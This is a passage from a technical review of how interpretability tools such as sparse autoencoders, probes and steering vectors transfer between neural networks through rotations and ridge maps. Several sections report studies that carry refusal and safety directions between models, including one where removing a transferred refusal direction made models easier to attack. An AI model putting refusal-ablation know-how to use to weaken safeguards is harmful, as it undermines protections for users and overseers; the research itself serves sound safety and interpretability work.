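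A likelier explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random decoder and moved little during training. If two directions each keep a cosine of 0.96 with their shared starting point but drift from it in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other is about 0.96² = 0.92, which is what McCann measured. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that decoder directions stay near their random start. Forcing every direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start reduced the explained variance by at most about 6%. McCann's autoencoders for Pythia also learned from only 65,536 tokens, or 16 per feature.

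McCann does not say whether the autoencoders shared an initialization, so this remains a conjecture. It is easy to check, because with a shared initialization, feature 17 of one autoencoder would usually match feature 17 of the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose say Google DeepMind told them that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed, and they think an earlier success in matching features across layers depended on this. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues more generally that runs with the same decoder initialization cannot establish that features are stable.

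### Why the fitted rotation looks random

McCann further argues that the rotation between two seeds is a uniformly random one. The evidence starts with its distance from the identity matrix I, which for any orthogonal R satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so its distance from the identity is about √(2d), or 32 for Pythia. The measured average was 31.99. A reordering that moves every coordinate also gives exactly 32, but McCann ruled this out by showing that the nearest reordering was only about 7% closer to R than the identity was, as expected for a random matrix.

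McCann also compared the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations and obtained a p-value of 1.000. This result adds little evidence, because the test assumes independent samples. The eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other, so they are much more evenly spaced than independent samples, and any matrix with eigenvalues spaced this evenly gets a p-value near one.

Noise is a more serious concern because the Procrustes fit discards the singular values. In directions where activations hardly vary, the fitted rotation is therefore close to arbitrary, regardless of how the models are actually related.

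A fitted rotation R can be almost as far from the identity as a random one even when little of importance has moved, as in McCann's comparison of two checkpoints from one training run of the bracket model. At the input, the model uses nine tokens and six numbers for position, so the centred activations span at most 14 of the 64 dimensions. The fitted rotation there was 10.4 from the identity, compared with the 11.3 expected of a random rotation, yet an autoencoder carried over unchanged still had an EV of at least 0.90. A map that kept the 14 used directions in place and rotated the other 50 at random would be about 10.0 from the identity.

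The Pythia seeds use different coordinates, as one would expect when the random starting weights favour no direction. Noise does not fully explain the result. If even five of the 512 directions had stayed in place, the distance would have been about 31.8, but the middle 80% of McCann's measurements lie between 31.94 and 32.03. The unchanged autoencoder also failed. However, a rotation fitted between two unrelated networks would look just as random, so the distances are not evidence that the seeds share features.

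### Steering vectors went untested after rotation

McCann's abstract lists steering vectors among the tools that a rotation transfers, but the experiments only transferred them without rotation. In bracket models with shared input and output weights, a vector for nesting depth had almost the same effect in models trained from other seeds as in its own. A second vector needed about four times the strength. A third vector had no effect in its own model at a strength that reduced accuracy in the others.

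For Pythia, McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from 20 contrasting sentences per class. All three changed the predictions of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they were built from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure was KL divergence, which captures how much the output probabilities change but not in which direction. So there's no evidence that the vectors made positive text negative. McCann also reports no control with random vectors of the same length, which might have changed the predictions as much.

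In an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann predicts that steering will work better after rotation. This is plausible because Murphy and Brostow's rotated vectors could make language models from other families produce a chosen word. Someone should still test the prediction between seeds, which would take little compute.

### Drift during a single training run

A developer who builds a probe partway through training would like it to work on later checkpoints too. McCann compared one layer of Pythia-70m after 3,000 steps with the same layer of the finished model, at 143,000 steps. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.907 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. A rotation raised the second score to 0.73.

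The rotation was 16.8 from the identity, about half the distance between seeds. By the formula above, the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated copy was 0.72, compared with about zero between seeds. Even with this smaller rotation, the tool failed without a correction.

The recovery after rotation was also worse than between two fully trained networks with different seeds, where EV was at least 0.85. The earlier checkpoint was taken only 2% of the way through training, and the model presumably learned things afterwards that no rotation of its early activations could recover. McCann calls this result the most dubious part of the work, because it rests on one pair of checkpoints, one layer and one seed. A series of closely spaced checkpoints would show whether drift slows enough late in training for a tool to keep working without refitting.

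### Two autoencoders trained on the same model

Sparse autoencoders add seed dependence that is unrelated to the model's coordinates. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of them on the same activations in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's random initialization. They matched features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of features appeared in just one.

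The share of features that reappear across seeds depends heavily on how one builds and trains the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and fewer active features per token. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied how many features may be active at once. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, retrained an autoencoder with only 15 features.

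| Study | Autoencoder | Features that recur across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 features | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features, k = 64 | about 75% on average |
| *Neighbor Crowding* | k = 64 | about 64% |
| *Neighbor Crowding* | k = 128 | about 56% |
| *Neighbor Crowding* | k = 256 | close to 0% |
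| Venhoff and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 15 features | 93% |

The criteria differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, required only the decoder directions to match.

Rotating the residual stream cannot remove these differences, because both autoencoders already read it in the same coordinates. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features reappear in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappears in almost none. Together, the unstable features span a region that does recur across seeds, so the autoencoders seem to learn different directions within it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Only 20% of the decoder directions in one seed could be reproduced by a single direction from another. Sparse combinations of several directions did much better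 than one-to-one matches at reproducing a graph of how features affect each other.

The unstable features may matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable features harmed the model's predictions more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less than half as often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger dictionaries should recover more of a model's true features, starting with the most common. In their experiments on text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature autoencoder had a match in every larger one. These findings are less reassuring for safety work if the feature of interest, such as one for deception, is rare.

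Features whose directions match closely can still affect a model's output differently. Karl Li trained autoencoders from different seeds on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, removed a feature, and compared the change in the model's output with the change from removing its match. Li counted the two features as equivalent when the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

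The reason is visible in the layer where the edit happens. There, the relative squared difference between what two matched features add is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between their patterns of firing, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With equal strengths, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.8, this comes to 0.48, nearly twice the limit, although the directions are almost parallel.

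The features of an autoencoder carried to another model may differ from those of a native autoencoder because of the map between the models or because of the native autoencoder's random initialization. The fair baseline is therefore the agreement between two native autoencoders with different initializations. If those two share only 42% of their features, a carried autoencoder that shares 40% with either has lost almost nothing by that measure. McCann's firing test avoids differences due to initialization by using one autoencoder throughout.

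### Using a rotation between seeds

There seems to be no published test of this kind on separately seeded models with billions of parameters. Developers rarely pretrain a large model several times, and they have little reason to release the extra copies. The public Pythia seeds go up to 410 million parameters, so a somewhat larger test is already possible. McCann proposes that the theory would fail if, for a model above 10 billion parameters, a rotation did not improve on the unrotated autoencoder. This test is too easy to pass, because the unrotated EV is usually negative and a map that only aligned the main axes would improve on it. A better test would compare the rotation with a ridge map and with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, and count the features that still fire on the right inputs.

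The evidence supports reusing an autoencoder on a second model by rotating its dictionary, then checking which features' descriptions still apply. The check involves running the same text through both models and computing a correlation for each feature, and it needs no labels. In Pythia, between 15% and 51% of features would have passed a threshold of 0.5. A new autoencoder would cover the second model better, but many of its features would have no counterpart in the old autoencoder, so researchers would have to work out what those features mean.

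McCann did not test probes, so the evidence about them is less direct. An autoencoder's encoder directions work much like probes, and their modest correlations after rotation suggest that some probes would lose much of their accuracy. A probe for a common concept with a strong signal may do better than a typical feature. Either way, a developer who retrains a model from a new seed should remeasure the rotated probe's false-alarm rate before relying on its old threshold.

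## Networks of different families, sizes and modalities

Two models from different developers usually differ in width, depth, tokenizer and training text, and sometimes in architecture. Orthogonal maps between transformer language models get only a little worse as the models become less alike, which is surprising because word translation became less accurate from Spanish to Finnish to Korean. The decline is large between language models and image classifiers. Few experiments change one thing at a time, so a gap between two families could come from their data as easily as from their design.

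### Vectors that describe a layer's effect on the output

Murphy and Brostow provide the most direct evidence on rotations between families. Their main tests align *Jacobian-lens vectors*, which describe how a layer affects the model's output, instead of ordinary activations. Adding a small vector δ to the residual stream at an earlier layer changes the final representation by about Jδ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) contains the derivative of every final coordinate with respect to every earlier one. The score of word t, which is the inner product of its output vector uₜ with the final representation, therefore changes by about

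uₜ·(Jδ) = (Jᵀuₜ)·δ

J depends on the text, so Murphy and Brostow average it over 256 passages of 128 tokens each. The Jacobian-lens vector of t is vₜ = Jᵀuₜ. A small push along vₜ raises the score of t more than a push of the same size in any other direction.

These vectors need no labelled examples, and any word that is a single token in both models provides a matching pair. Their inner products also predict the side effects of steering. Steering along the vector for "dog" changes the score of "puppy" in proportion to the inner product of the two vectors. Steering towards a word would therefore have the same pattern of side effects in two models with proportional Gram matrices. The prediction is approximate because it ignores nonlinear effects. In 19 language models, its rank correlation with the measured side effects averaged 0.70.

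### Language models from five families

Murphy and Brostow took 17 models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and sorted them into four size groups, from about 1 to 13 billion parameters. Pairing each model with the others in its group gives 56 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fitted a rotation and a ridge map on 6,000 words and steered the target model with the mapped vectors of 300 other words. They measured side effects on 2,499 further words and correlated them with the side effects of the target's own vector.

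| Layer and measure | Rotation | Ridge | Native vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle: intended word becomes the top prediction | 95.5% | 91.7% | 98.2% |
| Middle: correlation of side effects with native | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Late: rise in the word's log-probability | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.3 |
| Late: correlation of side effects with native | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |

Murphy and Brostow say that the rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map, meaning that the rotation's correlation is 92% of the linear map's. This doesn't mean that the rotated vector behaves 92% like the native one. Vectors from both maps promote the intended word about as well as the native vector does, but some of their side effects are wrong.

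Some of the agreement comes from the output vectors, which are similar across models before any layer is involved. A free linear map fitted to the output vectors alone reached a side-effect correlation of 0.68 at both depths, not far below the rotation's 0.72 in late layers. The layers matter more near the input, at 20–33% of the model's depth, where the output vectors scored 0.44–0.48 and ridge maps between Jacobian-lens vectors scored 0.85–0.86.

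The results don't depend on this unusual kind of vector, though. When Murphy and Brostow represented each word by its average activation, the correlations were 0.81 for the rotation and 0.89 for ridge.

The side effects of a rotated vector seem to depend more on the model that receives it than on the model it came from. Within a single target model, the side effects of the rotated vector and the native one had a correlation of 0.72–0.78. The correlation was only 0.44–0.51 when two models from different families were each steered with their own Jacobian-lens vector for the same word. A developer who has catalogued a vector's side effects in one model would therefore need to measure them again after rotating it into another.

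Single words are also an easy case for alignment. Murphy and Brostow built vectors for seven personality traits in four instruction-tuned models and transferred them between the models with a rotation fitted on the activations of ordinary words. Every trait they could test moved in the intended direction, but the effect averaged 57% of that of the target model's own vectors (95% interval 38–78%). Probes can transfer better across families. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with linear maps fitted by ridge regression, and the probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes.

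### Does transfer need a minimum size?

Ayushi Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) reported that steering vectors for most concepts transfer between models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters, and that transfer gets worse below that size. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, found no such threshold. They transferred a direction that makes a model refuse requests, and in their two smallest targets, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, it had 97% and 102% of the native direction's effect. Across 110 model pairs, neither size nor family made much difference.

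The choice of steering strength could explain the disagreement. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, notes that Agarwal measured win rates at a chosen strength. Armstrong and colleagues tested each target at the lowest strength at which its own vector worked, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 times the typical length of an activation. At one fixed strength, some of these models would have looked hard to steer even with their own vectors. Pinto also shows that using a single strength can be misleading when comparing chat and agent settings. In all five cases that could be scored, the same vector looked stronger in the agent setting at one strength and weaker at another. The fitting data may also have contributed to the disagreement, because Armstrong and colleagues added prompts of the kind that the refusal direction separates.

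Other results count against a sharp threshold. In Murphy and Brostow's experiments, the similarity between families (measured by debiased CKA) rose by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, with most of the growth below about one billion. Language models from 160 million to 32 billion parameters were about equally good sources of vectors for steering image classifiers. *VERS* (2026) tested a much larger size gap within one family, using ridge maps to carry a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to larger ones with up to 235 billion. The direction shortened the reasoning of every model tested. A more complex tool, which explains activations in words, worked only partly in the larger models.

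Alignment can also fail between closely related models. Chen and colleagues transferred language-steering vectors from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 2-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's own vectors reached 31% accuracy for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech, while the transferred vectors reached 1% and 2%. Vectors for languages that are common in training text transferred better, and for these vectors the rarity of the language mattered more than the family of the model.

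### Text, images and two denominators

Murphy and Brostow also mapped words into three kinds of models that handle images: Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures; SDXL, which generates pictures from text; and 19 vision transformers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes without seeing the class names. The table below gives the rotation's effect as a share of the ridge map's effect and as a share of the native vector's.

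| Transfer | What the score measures | Share of ridge | Share of native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models, late layers | rise in the word's log-probability | 100% | 102% |
| Language model to Qwen3-VL | how often it names the new object | 104% | 88% |
| Language model to SDXL | how often the new object appears | 83% | 62% |
| Language model to image classifier | rise in the class's score over the others | 84% | 23% |
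| Image classifier to language model | rise in the class name's score over the others | 85% | 20% |

The share of ridge shows how much is lost by not allowing the map to stretch the space. It stays above 80% in every row, so a rotation is nearly as good as any linear map here. The share of native shows how well the carried vector works, and it falls to about a fifth between language models and image classifiers. Reporting only the share of ridge would make that transfer look successful.

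Even the share of the native effect can mislead when native vectors differ in strength. From image classifiers to language models, rotated activations reached 44% of their native effect and Jacobian-lens vectors reached 20%. But the native effects were 6.9 and 15.7 nats (units of log-odds) respectively, so both carried vectors raised the log-odds of the class name by about 3 nats. The shares for Qwen3-VL and SDXL can also mislead because their scores are percentages of images, which cannot exceed 100%. A native vector that succeeds on 99% of images may be stronger than it needs to be, so a carried vector with 88% of its success rate does not necessarily have 88% of its strength.

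When Murphy and Brostow put two dog photographs side by side and steered one half of the image from "dog" to another object, in 92% of tests Qwen3-VL named the new object only in that half. However, Qwen3-VL learned from paired images and text, so its training had already connected the two. In SDXL, the vectors enter through the text encoders, so the map joins one text model to another. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) also links two text models, using a map fitted on harmless data to carry a safety direction from Llama 3.1 to an image generator's text encoder. Poppi and colleagues report that applying the direction cut the success rate of attacks from 31% to 3%.

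The image classifiers are the cleanest test of modality because their training used no text. All 437 combinations of a classifier and a language model gave a positive effect in both directions, which would be very unlikely if the two had nothing in common. But about two-thirds of the effect also appeared in closely related classes. For example, a vector for one breed of dog may mostly make the classifier favour dogs in general. Part of the weakness may come from the fit, which used fewer than 600 class names and so covered fewer than 600 dimensions.

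The training objective and output layer can matter as much as the modality. Murphy and Brostow attached a linear classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, image models trained without labels. The activations of these models agreed with those of language models on 21.5% of nearest neighbours, after correcting for chance. Jacobian-lens vectors agreed on 14.0%, less than the 17.4% Murphy and Brostow measured after replacing the image models' trained layers with random ones. Two networks can therefore have similar activations even when their layers affect the output quite differently.

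### Models that are not transformers

Murphy and Brostow compared five families of video transformers with R(2+1)D-18 on the same task, video classification. R(2+1)D-18 is built only from convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels and frames. Its Jacobian-lens vectors matched those of the transformers at least as well as the transformers' vectors matched one another. It has neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm, so the match is further evidence that normalisation is not what makes rotations work.

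State-space models are the main alternative to transformers among language models. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, whereas a state-space model such as Mamba compresses all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared Mamba with four transformers of similar size. The study ran 160 short texts through each model and checked whether each text had the same nearest neighbour in two models. At the final layer, the neighbours matched for 39% of texts between two transformers and 23% between Mamba and a transformer, where chance is below 1%.

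Mamba wasn't the hardest model to map, although it seems the least similar to the others in the group. Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps between all pairs of models and tested whether a held-out text's mapped vector was nearest to the same text's vector in the other model. The most accurate of the 20 maps, at 97%, was between Mamba and SmolLM2, a transformer. Rotations into a space shared by all five models also worked for Mamba, though its pairing with Qwen2.5 was the weakest, at just under 80% on one of two sets of texts.

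Aligning a state-space model requires choosing which of its vectors to use. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) examined a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Across ten unrelated sentences, the model's internal states had an average pairwise cosine of 0.9999, while its averaged outputs had an average pairwise cosine of 0.45. A probe trained on the internal states to detect ungrammatical sentences classified every sentence the same way. A poor alignment between such states and a transformer's activations would be weak evidence about the architectures, because the outputs carry information that a simple probe cannot recover from the states.

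*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also provides some evidence, using a rotation to carry a refusal direction from transformers to other architectures, including RWKV-6 and Zamba2. Removing the rotated direction made all of these models easier to attack, while removing a random direction carried by the same map had much less effect. This control was easy to beat because any overlap between the random direction and the target's own refusal direction had first been removed. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs would be a stricter test.

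### Which layers to pair

A map between models of different depths also needs a rule for pairing their layers. The usual rule is relative depth, which pairs layer 16 of 32 with layer 24 of 48. Murphy and Brostow used it between language models. Another rule pairs layers at the same distance from the output. Both assume that each layer has a single counterpart.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn the pairing from data. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each target layer from a weighted average of all the source layers:

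x̃ₗ = αₗ₁x₁ + αₗ₂x₂ + …

Here xⱼ is the activation at source layer j, and the weights αₗⱼ are positive and add up to one for each target layer l. A small attention network computes the weights for each prompt. A second, partly nonlinear network then converts the weighted average into the target's coordinates.

MATCHA was trained on about a thousand conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. On held-out prompts, its predicted activation was closest to the target model's real activation for the same prompt in 81–85% of cases, compared with 69–76% for a version that used the same conversion network but paired layers by relative depth. The gains were largest between models from different families, and pairs with a Gemma model did worse than the rest. The learned layer weights mostly followed relative depth but spread over a band of neighbouring layers, and keeping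 only the layer with the largest weight in each band made the results clearly worse.

Neighbouring layers of the residual stream contain much of the same information, and averaging them may simply reduce noise, so this result does not show that a target layer performs the functions of several source layers. The improvement was also much smaller when measured by the overlap between the five most likely next tokens for the predicted and the real activations, which is closer to behaviour. On this measure, MATCHA scored 0.42–0.46, at most 0.014 above the best fixed pairing.

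Probes and steering interventions worked better when transferred with MATCHA than with fixed pairings. MATCHA's weights change with every prompt, so it cannot rotate a direction once and store the result. Instead, Sudakov and colleagues run the map on every prompt to convert the new model's activations into the coordinates of the model that has the probe or intervention, apply it there, and convert any change back.

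Whether a rotation is good enough may also depend on the layer's depth. Gabriel and colleagues found that rotations reached 91% accuracy at the final layer, compared with 82% for unconstrained linear maps. In the middle layers, rotations fell to 26–40%, while linear maps reached 56–67%. Murphy and Brostow found a much smaller gap at mid-depth, probably because the two studies used different vectors. Gabriel and colleagues averaged ordinary activations over whole texts, and in the middle of their transformers, two directions held at least 98% of the variance. A rotation cannot correct a mismatch between such uneven spreads. Gabriel and colleagues also fitted the maps on only 128 texts, so their middle-layer result may understate how well rotations work.

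### Measuring the distance between two networks

Linguists can measure how far apart two languages are without using word vectors. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) used one such measure, from the URIEL database of grammatical features. It trained probes in 17 languages, applied each to the other 16, and found that accuracy fell as grammatical distance grew (correlation −0.66). This correlation is hard to interpret because the probes for distant languages were also less accurate in their own language. The effects of steering did not follow grammatical distance.

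Networks have no equivalent of URIEL. Two models may share an architecture, a developer or a training set, but no established rule converts these facts into a number. We can instead compare the activations themselves before fitting a map, for instance by correlating the two tables of cosines, but a low score does not reliably predict failure. Mamba had the lowest raw similarity in its group and the best single linear map. Murphy and Brostow found a more extreme case in Qwen3-VL, whose image activations had a correlation of 0.07 with those of language models, below the 0.12 that shuffled words sometimes reach. A rotation fitted to the same kinds of activations still made the model name the new object in 41% of tests. The correlation was based on only 27 object classes, so it may have missed real similarity.

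Like CKA, any distance is symmetric. It gives a single number for each pair of models, so it cannot show that one model is a hard target whatever the source. Among the video classifiers, the transformer VideoMAE was the hardest target for the convolutional network and for every other source, with success rates of 12–37%. The convolutional network's vectors had success rates of 57–98% in the four other transformers. A developer who wants to reuse a tool would do better to try several sources on the intended target than to look for the source that most resembles it.

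## What the training data and the fitting data must cover

Researchers studying word vectors blamed many failures on "differing corpora", meaning that the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text. With networks, the problem can lie either in the text each model learned from or in the prompts run through both models to fit the map. Different training text can make the models arrange their concepts differently, and nobody can undo that without retraining. Poorly chosen prompts don't affect the models, but they make the map miss part of the relation between the two models. A few dozen extra prompts can be enough to fix that.

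### A refusal direction carried by different prompts

Armstrong and colleagues isolated the effect of the fitting prompts by keeping the models fixed. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they fitted ridge maps between the two residual streams, with every activation scaled to length one.

Their main tool was a refusal direction, the mean activation on 128 harmful requests minus the mean on 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. They measured the carried direction by

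recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − refusals without steering) / (refusals with the native direction − refusals without steering)

Mistral-7B rarely refuses anything, so it served only as a source, which left 100 pairs for this test.

A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains recovered 54% of the native effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data, without labels, raised recovery to 102%. A map fitted only on arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset recovered 2%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. A nonlinear map fitted on the ordinary questions also recovered 54%, so the first map's rigidity did not cause the shortfall.

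They also transferred a sentiment probe and a "correctness direction", which is used to pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions from the ARC and TruthfulQA datasets. The table gives recovery, except for sentiment, where it gives the difference in accuracy from the native probe.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 points |
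| Ordinary questions and the tool's kind of prompt | 102% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 |
| The tool's kind of prompt only | 101% | 87% | 99% | −1.4 |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 |
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | −32.0 |

The ARC score in the first row is low even though 600 of the ordinary questions came from ARC. The ordinary prompts contained only questions, while the correctness direction is applied to activations for a question followed by a proposed answer. The fitting prompts need to match the probe's inputs in format as well as topic. A deception probe applied to the end of a model's reply would presumably need fitting prompts that include replies.

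Extra prompts helped less when the test was to remove refusal by deleting the direction from every layer. Recovery rose only from 71% to 82%, probably because a direction estimated at one layer matches the other layers poorly. With a separate map and direction for each layer, recovery was 101%.

Ordinary text is sometimes enough to fit a map that transfers a safety direction. Poppi and colleagues fitted their maps to image generators on 27,000 harmless texts. In the two generators where a random direction had little effect, the safety direction transferred by a ridge map reduced unsafe images by 85% and 89% as much as the native direction did. Captions and encyclopaedia articles probably vary somewhat in how violent or sexual they are, whereas ordinary questions hardly vary in whether a chatbot should refuse them.

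### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues derive a score for how well a set of fitting prompts covers a tool. Suppose the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, so that y = Ax + b + noise, where the noise averages to zero. If δ is a steering vector in the source model, the native vector in the target model is Aδ on average.

The ridge map is W = M(C + λI)⁻¹, where M is the cross-product matrix and C is the spread of the source activations. Under the assumption above, M equals AC on average, so the carried vector Wδ is AC(C + λI)⁻¹δ on average. Subtracting the native vector leaves

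Wδ − Aδ = −λA(C + λI)⁻¹δ

To see how large this error is, take the main axes of the source activations. Let sᵢ be the total squared spread of the fitting data along axis i, and aᵢ the component of δ along that axis. The penalty shrinks aᵢ to the share sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of its original size. The coverage score c compares the length of what remains with the original length:

c² = Σ aᵢ² (sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ))² / Σ aᵢ²

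It ranges from 0 to 1. Computing it requires no labels from the target.

The share kept and the share lost on each axis add up to one, so their squares add up to at most one. The lost part of δ therefore has a length of at most ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). The matrix A can enlarge this by at most its largest stretch factor, written ‖A‖ here. Dividing by the length of the native vector gives a bound on the angle θ between the average carried vector and the average native one:

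sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖ ‖δ‖ / ‖Aδ‖

If the models differ by a rotation and a uniform scaling, κ equals 1. κ is larger when A stretches other directions more than it stretches δ. For refusal, the ordinary questions had an average coverage of 0.88, which allows an angle of up to 28° when κ is 1. Adding all the harmful and harmless prompts raised coverage to 0.995 and lowered the limit to 6°.

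Suppose the fitting data never varies along the tool, which here is a refusal vector. The first coordinate of the source stands for the topic of a request and the second for how harmful it is, and the target is the source turned anticlockwise by 90°. All the fitting prompts are equally harmless, so the centred source points are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with partners (0, 2) and (0, −2). The spread is 8 along the first axis and 0 along the second. With λ = 2, the ridge map sends (1, 0) to (0, 0.8), but it sends the refusal vector (0, 1) to (0, 0), whereas the native vector is (−1, 0). The carried tool is therefore zero, and so is its coverage.

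Adding the source points (0, 1) and (0, −1) with their partners raises the spread along the second axis to 2. Coverage becomes 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, and the carried vector is (−0.5, 0), which has the right direction but half the length. The lost length does no harm if one rescales the vector before using it, as Armstrong and colleagues do, so a few prompts can be enough.

In more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67–0.71 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, recovery averaged 99% in runs with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% in runs with coverage below 0.8. However, coverage scores aren't comparable across tools. The ordinary questions covered the TruthfulQA direction less well than the refusal direction (0.64 against 0.88), yet recovered more of its effect.

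Developers also can't use coverage to choose a source model. Under the general map, its correlation with refusal recovery across pairs was −0.05. A better check is to replace the target's activations on ordinary prompts with mapped ones from each source and measure how much the next-token predictions change. Choosing the source that changed the predictions least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight.

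### How a rotation fills uncovered directions

Armstrong and colleagues did not test rotations in that study, but the small example shows how one would behave. Without the harmful prompts, the singular values of the cross-product matrix are 8 and 0. The rotation must send (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it can send the refusal vector to either (−1, 0) or (1, 0) without any error on the fitting pairs. The first is correct, and the second is its opposite, which might make the model less likely to refuse. The ridge map returned a zero vector, which at least makes the problem visible.

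If the pairs span only r of k dimensions, they leave (k − r)(k − r − 1)/2 of the rotation's parameters free, by Li's count. With 600 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, about 6.1 million of the rotation's 8.4 million parameters are undetermined. Even a large set of pairs can leave many parameters undetermined if the pairs vary in only a few directions. *ROSETTA* (2026), which aligns 128-dimensional features from two modalities, reports that the data determine only a small part of its rotations.

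*Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data* (2020) removes the ambiguity by adding a multiple of a guessed rotation to the cross-product matrix before factoring it. The fitted rotation then follows the guess in directions the fitting data doesn't cover. Two separately trained networks have unrelated coordinates, so a useful guess would have to be fitted on other data, such as a broader set of prompts.

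When the prompts cover only part of a tool, a rotation can be worse than a ridge map even if the models differ by a rotation. Suppose the data fully cover a share p of the tool's squared length and miss the rest. A lightly penalised ridge map drops the missing part, so the carried vector has a cosine of √p with the native one. A rotation keeps the covered part but points the missing part in an arbitrary direction, so the cosine is only about p if many directions are uncovered. For p = 0.5, the cosines are about 0.71 for ridge and 0.50 for the rotation.

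The rotation works better once the data vary at least a little in every direction the tool uses and the noise is small, because it doesn't shrink weakly covered directions. Li finds that when the source varies equally in every direction, the error from noise is of order σ√(k/m) for m pairs with noise of standard deviation σ, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs.

When an experiment seems to rule out rotations, the cause may be poor data coverage. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps between 20 pairs of language models and measured R², the share of the target's variance that a map explains on held-out questions. Ridge maps scored 0.34 on TruthfulQA and 0.26 on GSM8K, while rotations scored −0.56 and −1.29. They concluded that a rotation can't relate the models.

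But R² penalises a map that cannot shrink its predictions. If the predictions vary as much as the true activations and have a correlation of ρ with them, R² equals 2ρ − 1. A rotation whose predictions are uncorrelated with the true activations therefore scores −1, while a useless ridge map can score about 0 by always predicting the mean. They also seem to have used only 200 questions to fit maps between spaces with more than a thousand dimensions, and apparently didn't allow for a difference between the two spaces' means. Murphy and Brostow's rotations, which were fitted on 6,000 words, worked far better.

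### Why maps fail in a new domain

*Thinking in Different Spaces* also reported that maps fail outside the domain they were fitted on. In all 20 pairs, a ridge map fitted on TruthfulQA failed on GSM8K, with an average R² of −3.83. Maps fitted on GSM8K and tested on TruthfulQA had an average R² of −1.73. The paper concluded that models keep verbal and mathematical reasoning in separate, orthogonal subspaces.

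The later study by Armstrong and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that the maps failed because they had to extrapolate. The researchers repeated the test with nine domains. Maps fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 within that domain and −1.94 outside it. But a single linear map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47, which would be unlikely if the relation between the two models changed from domain to domain. A map fitted on eight domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth.

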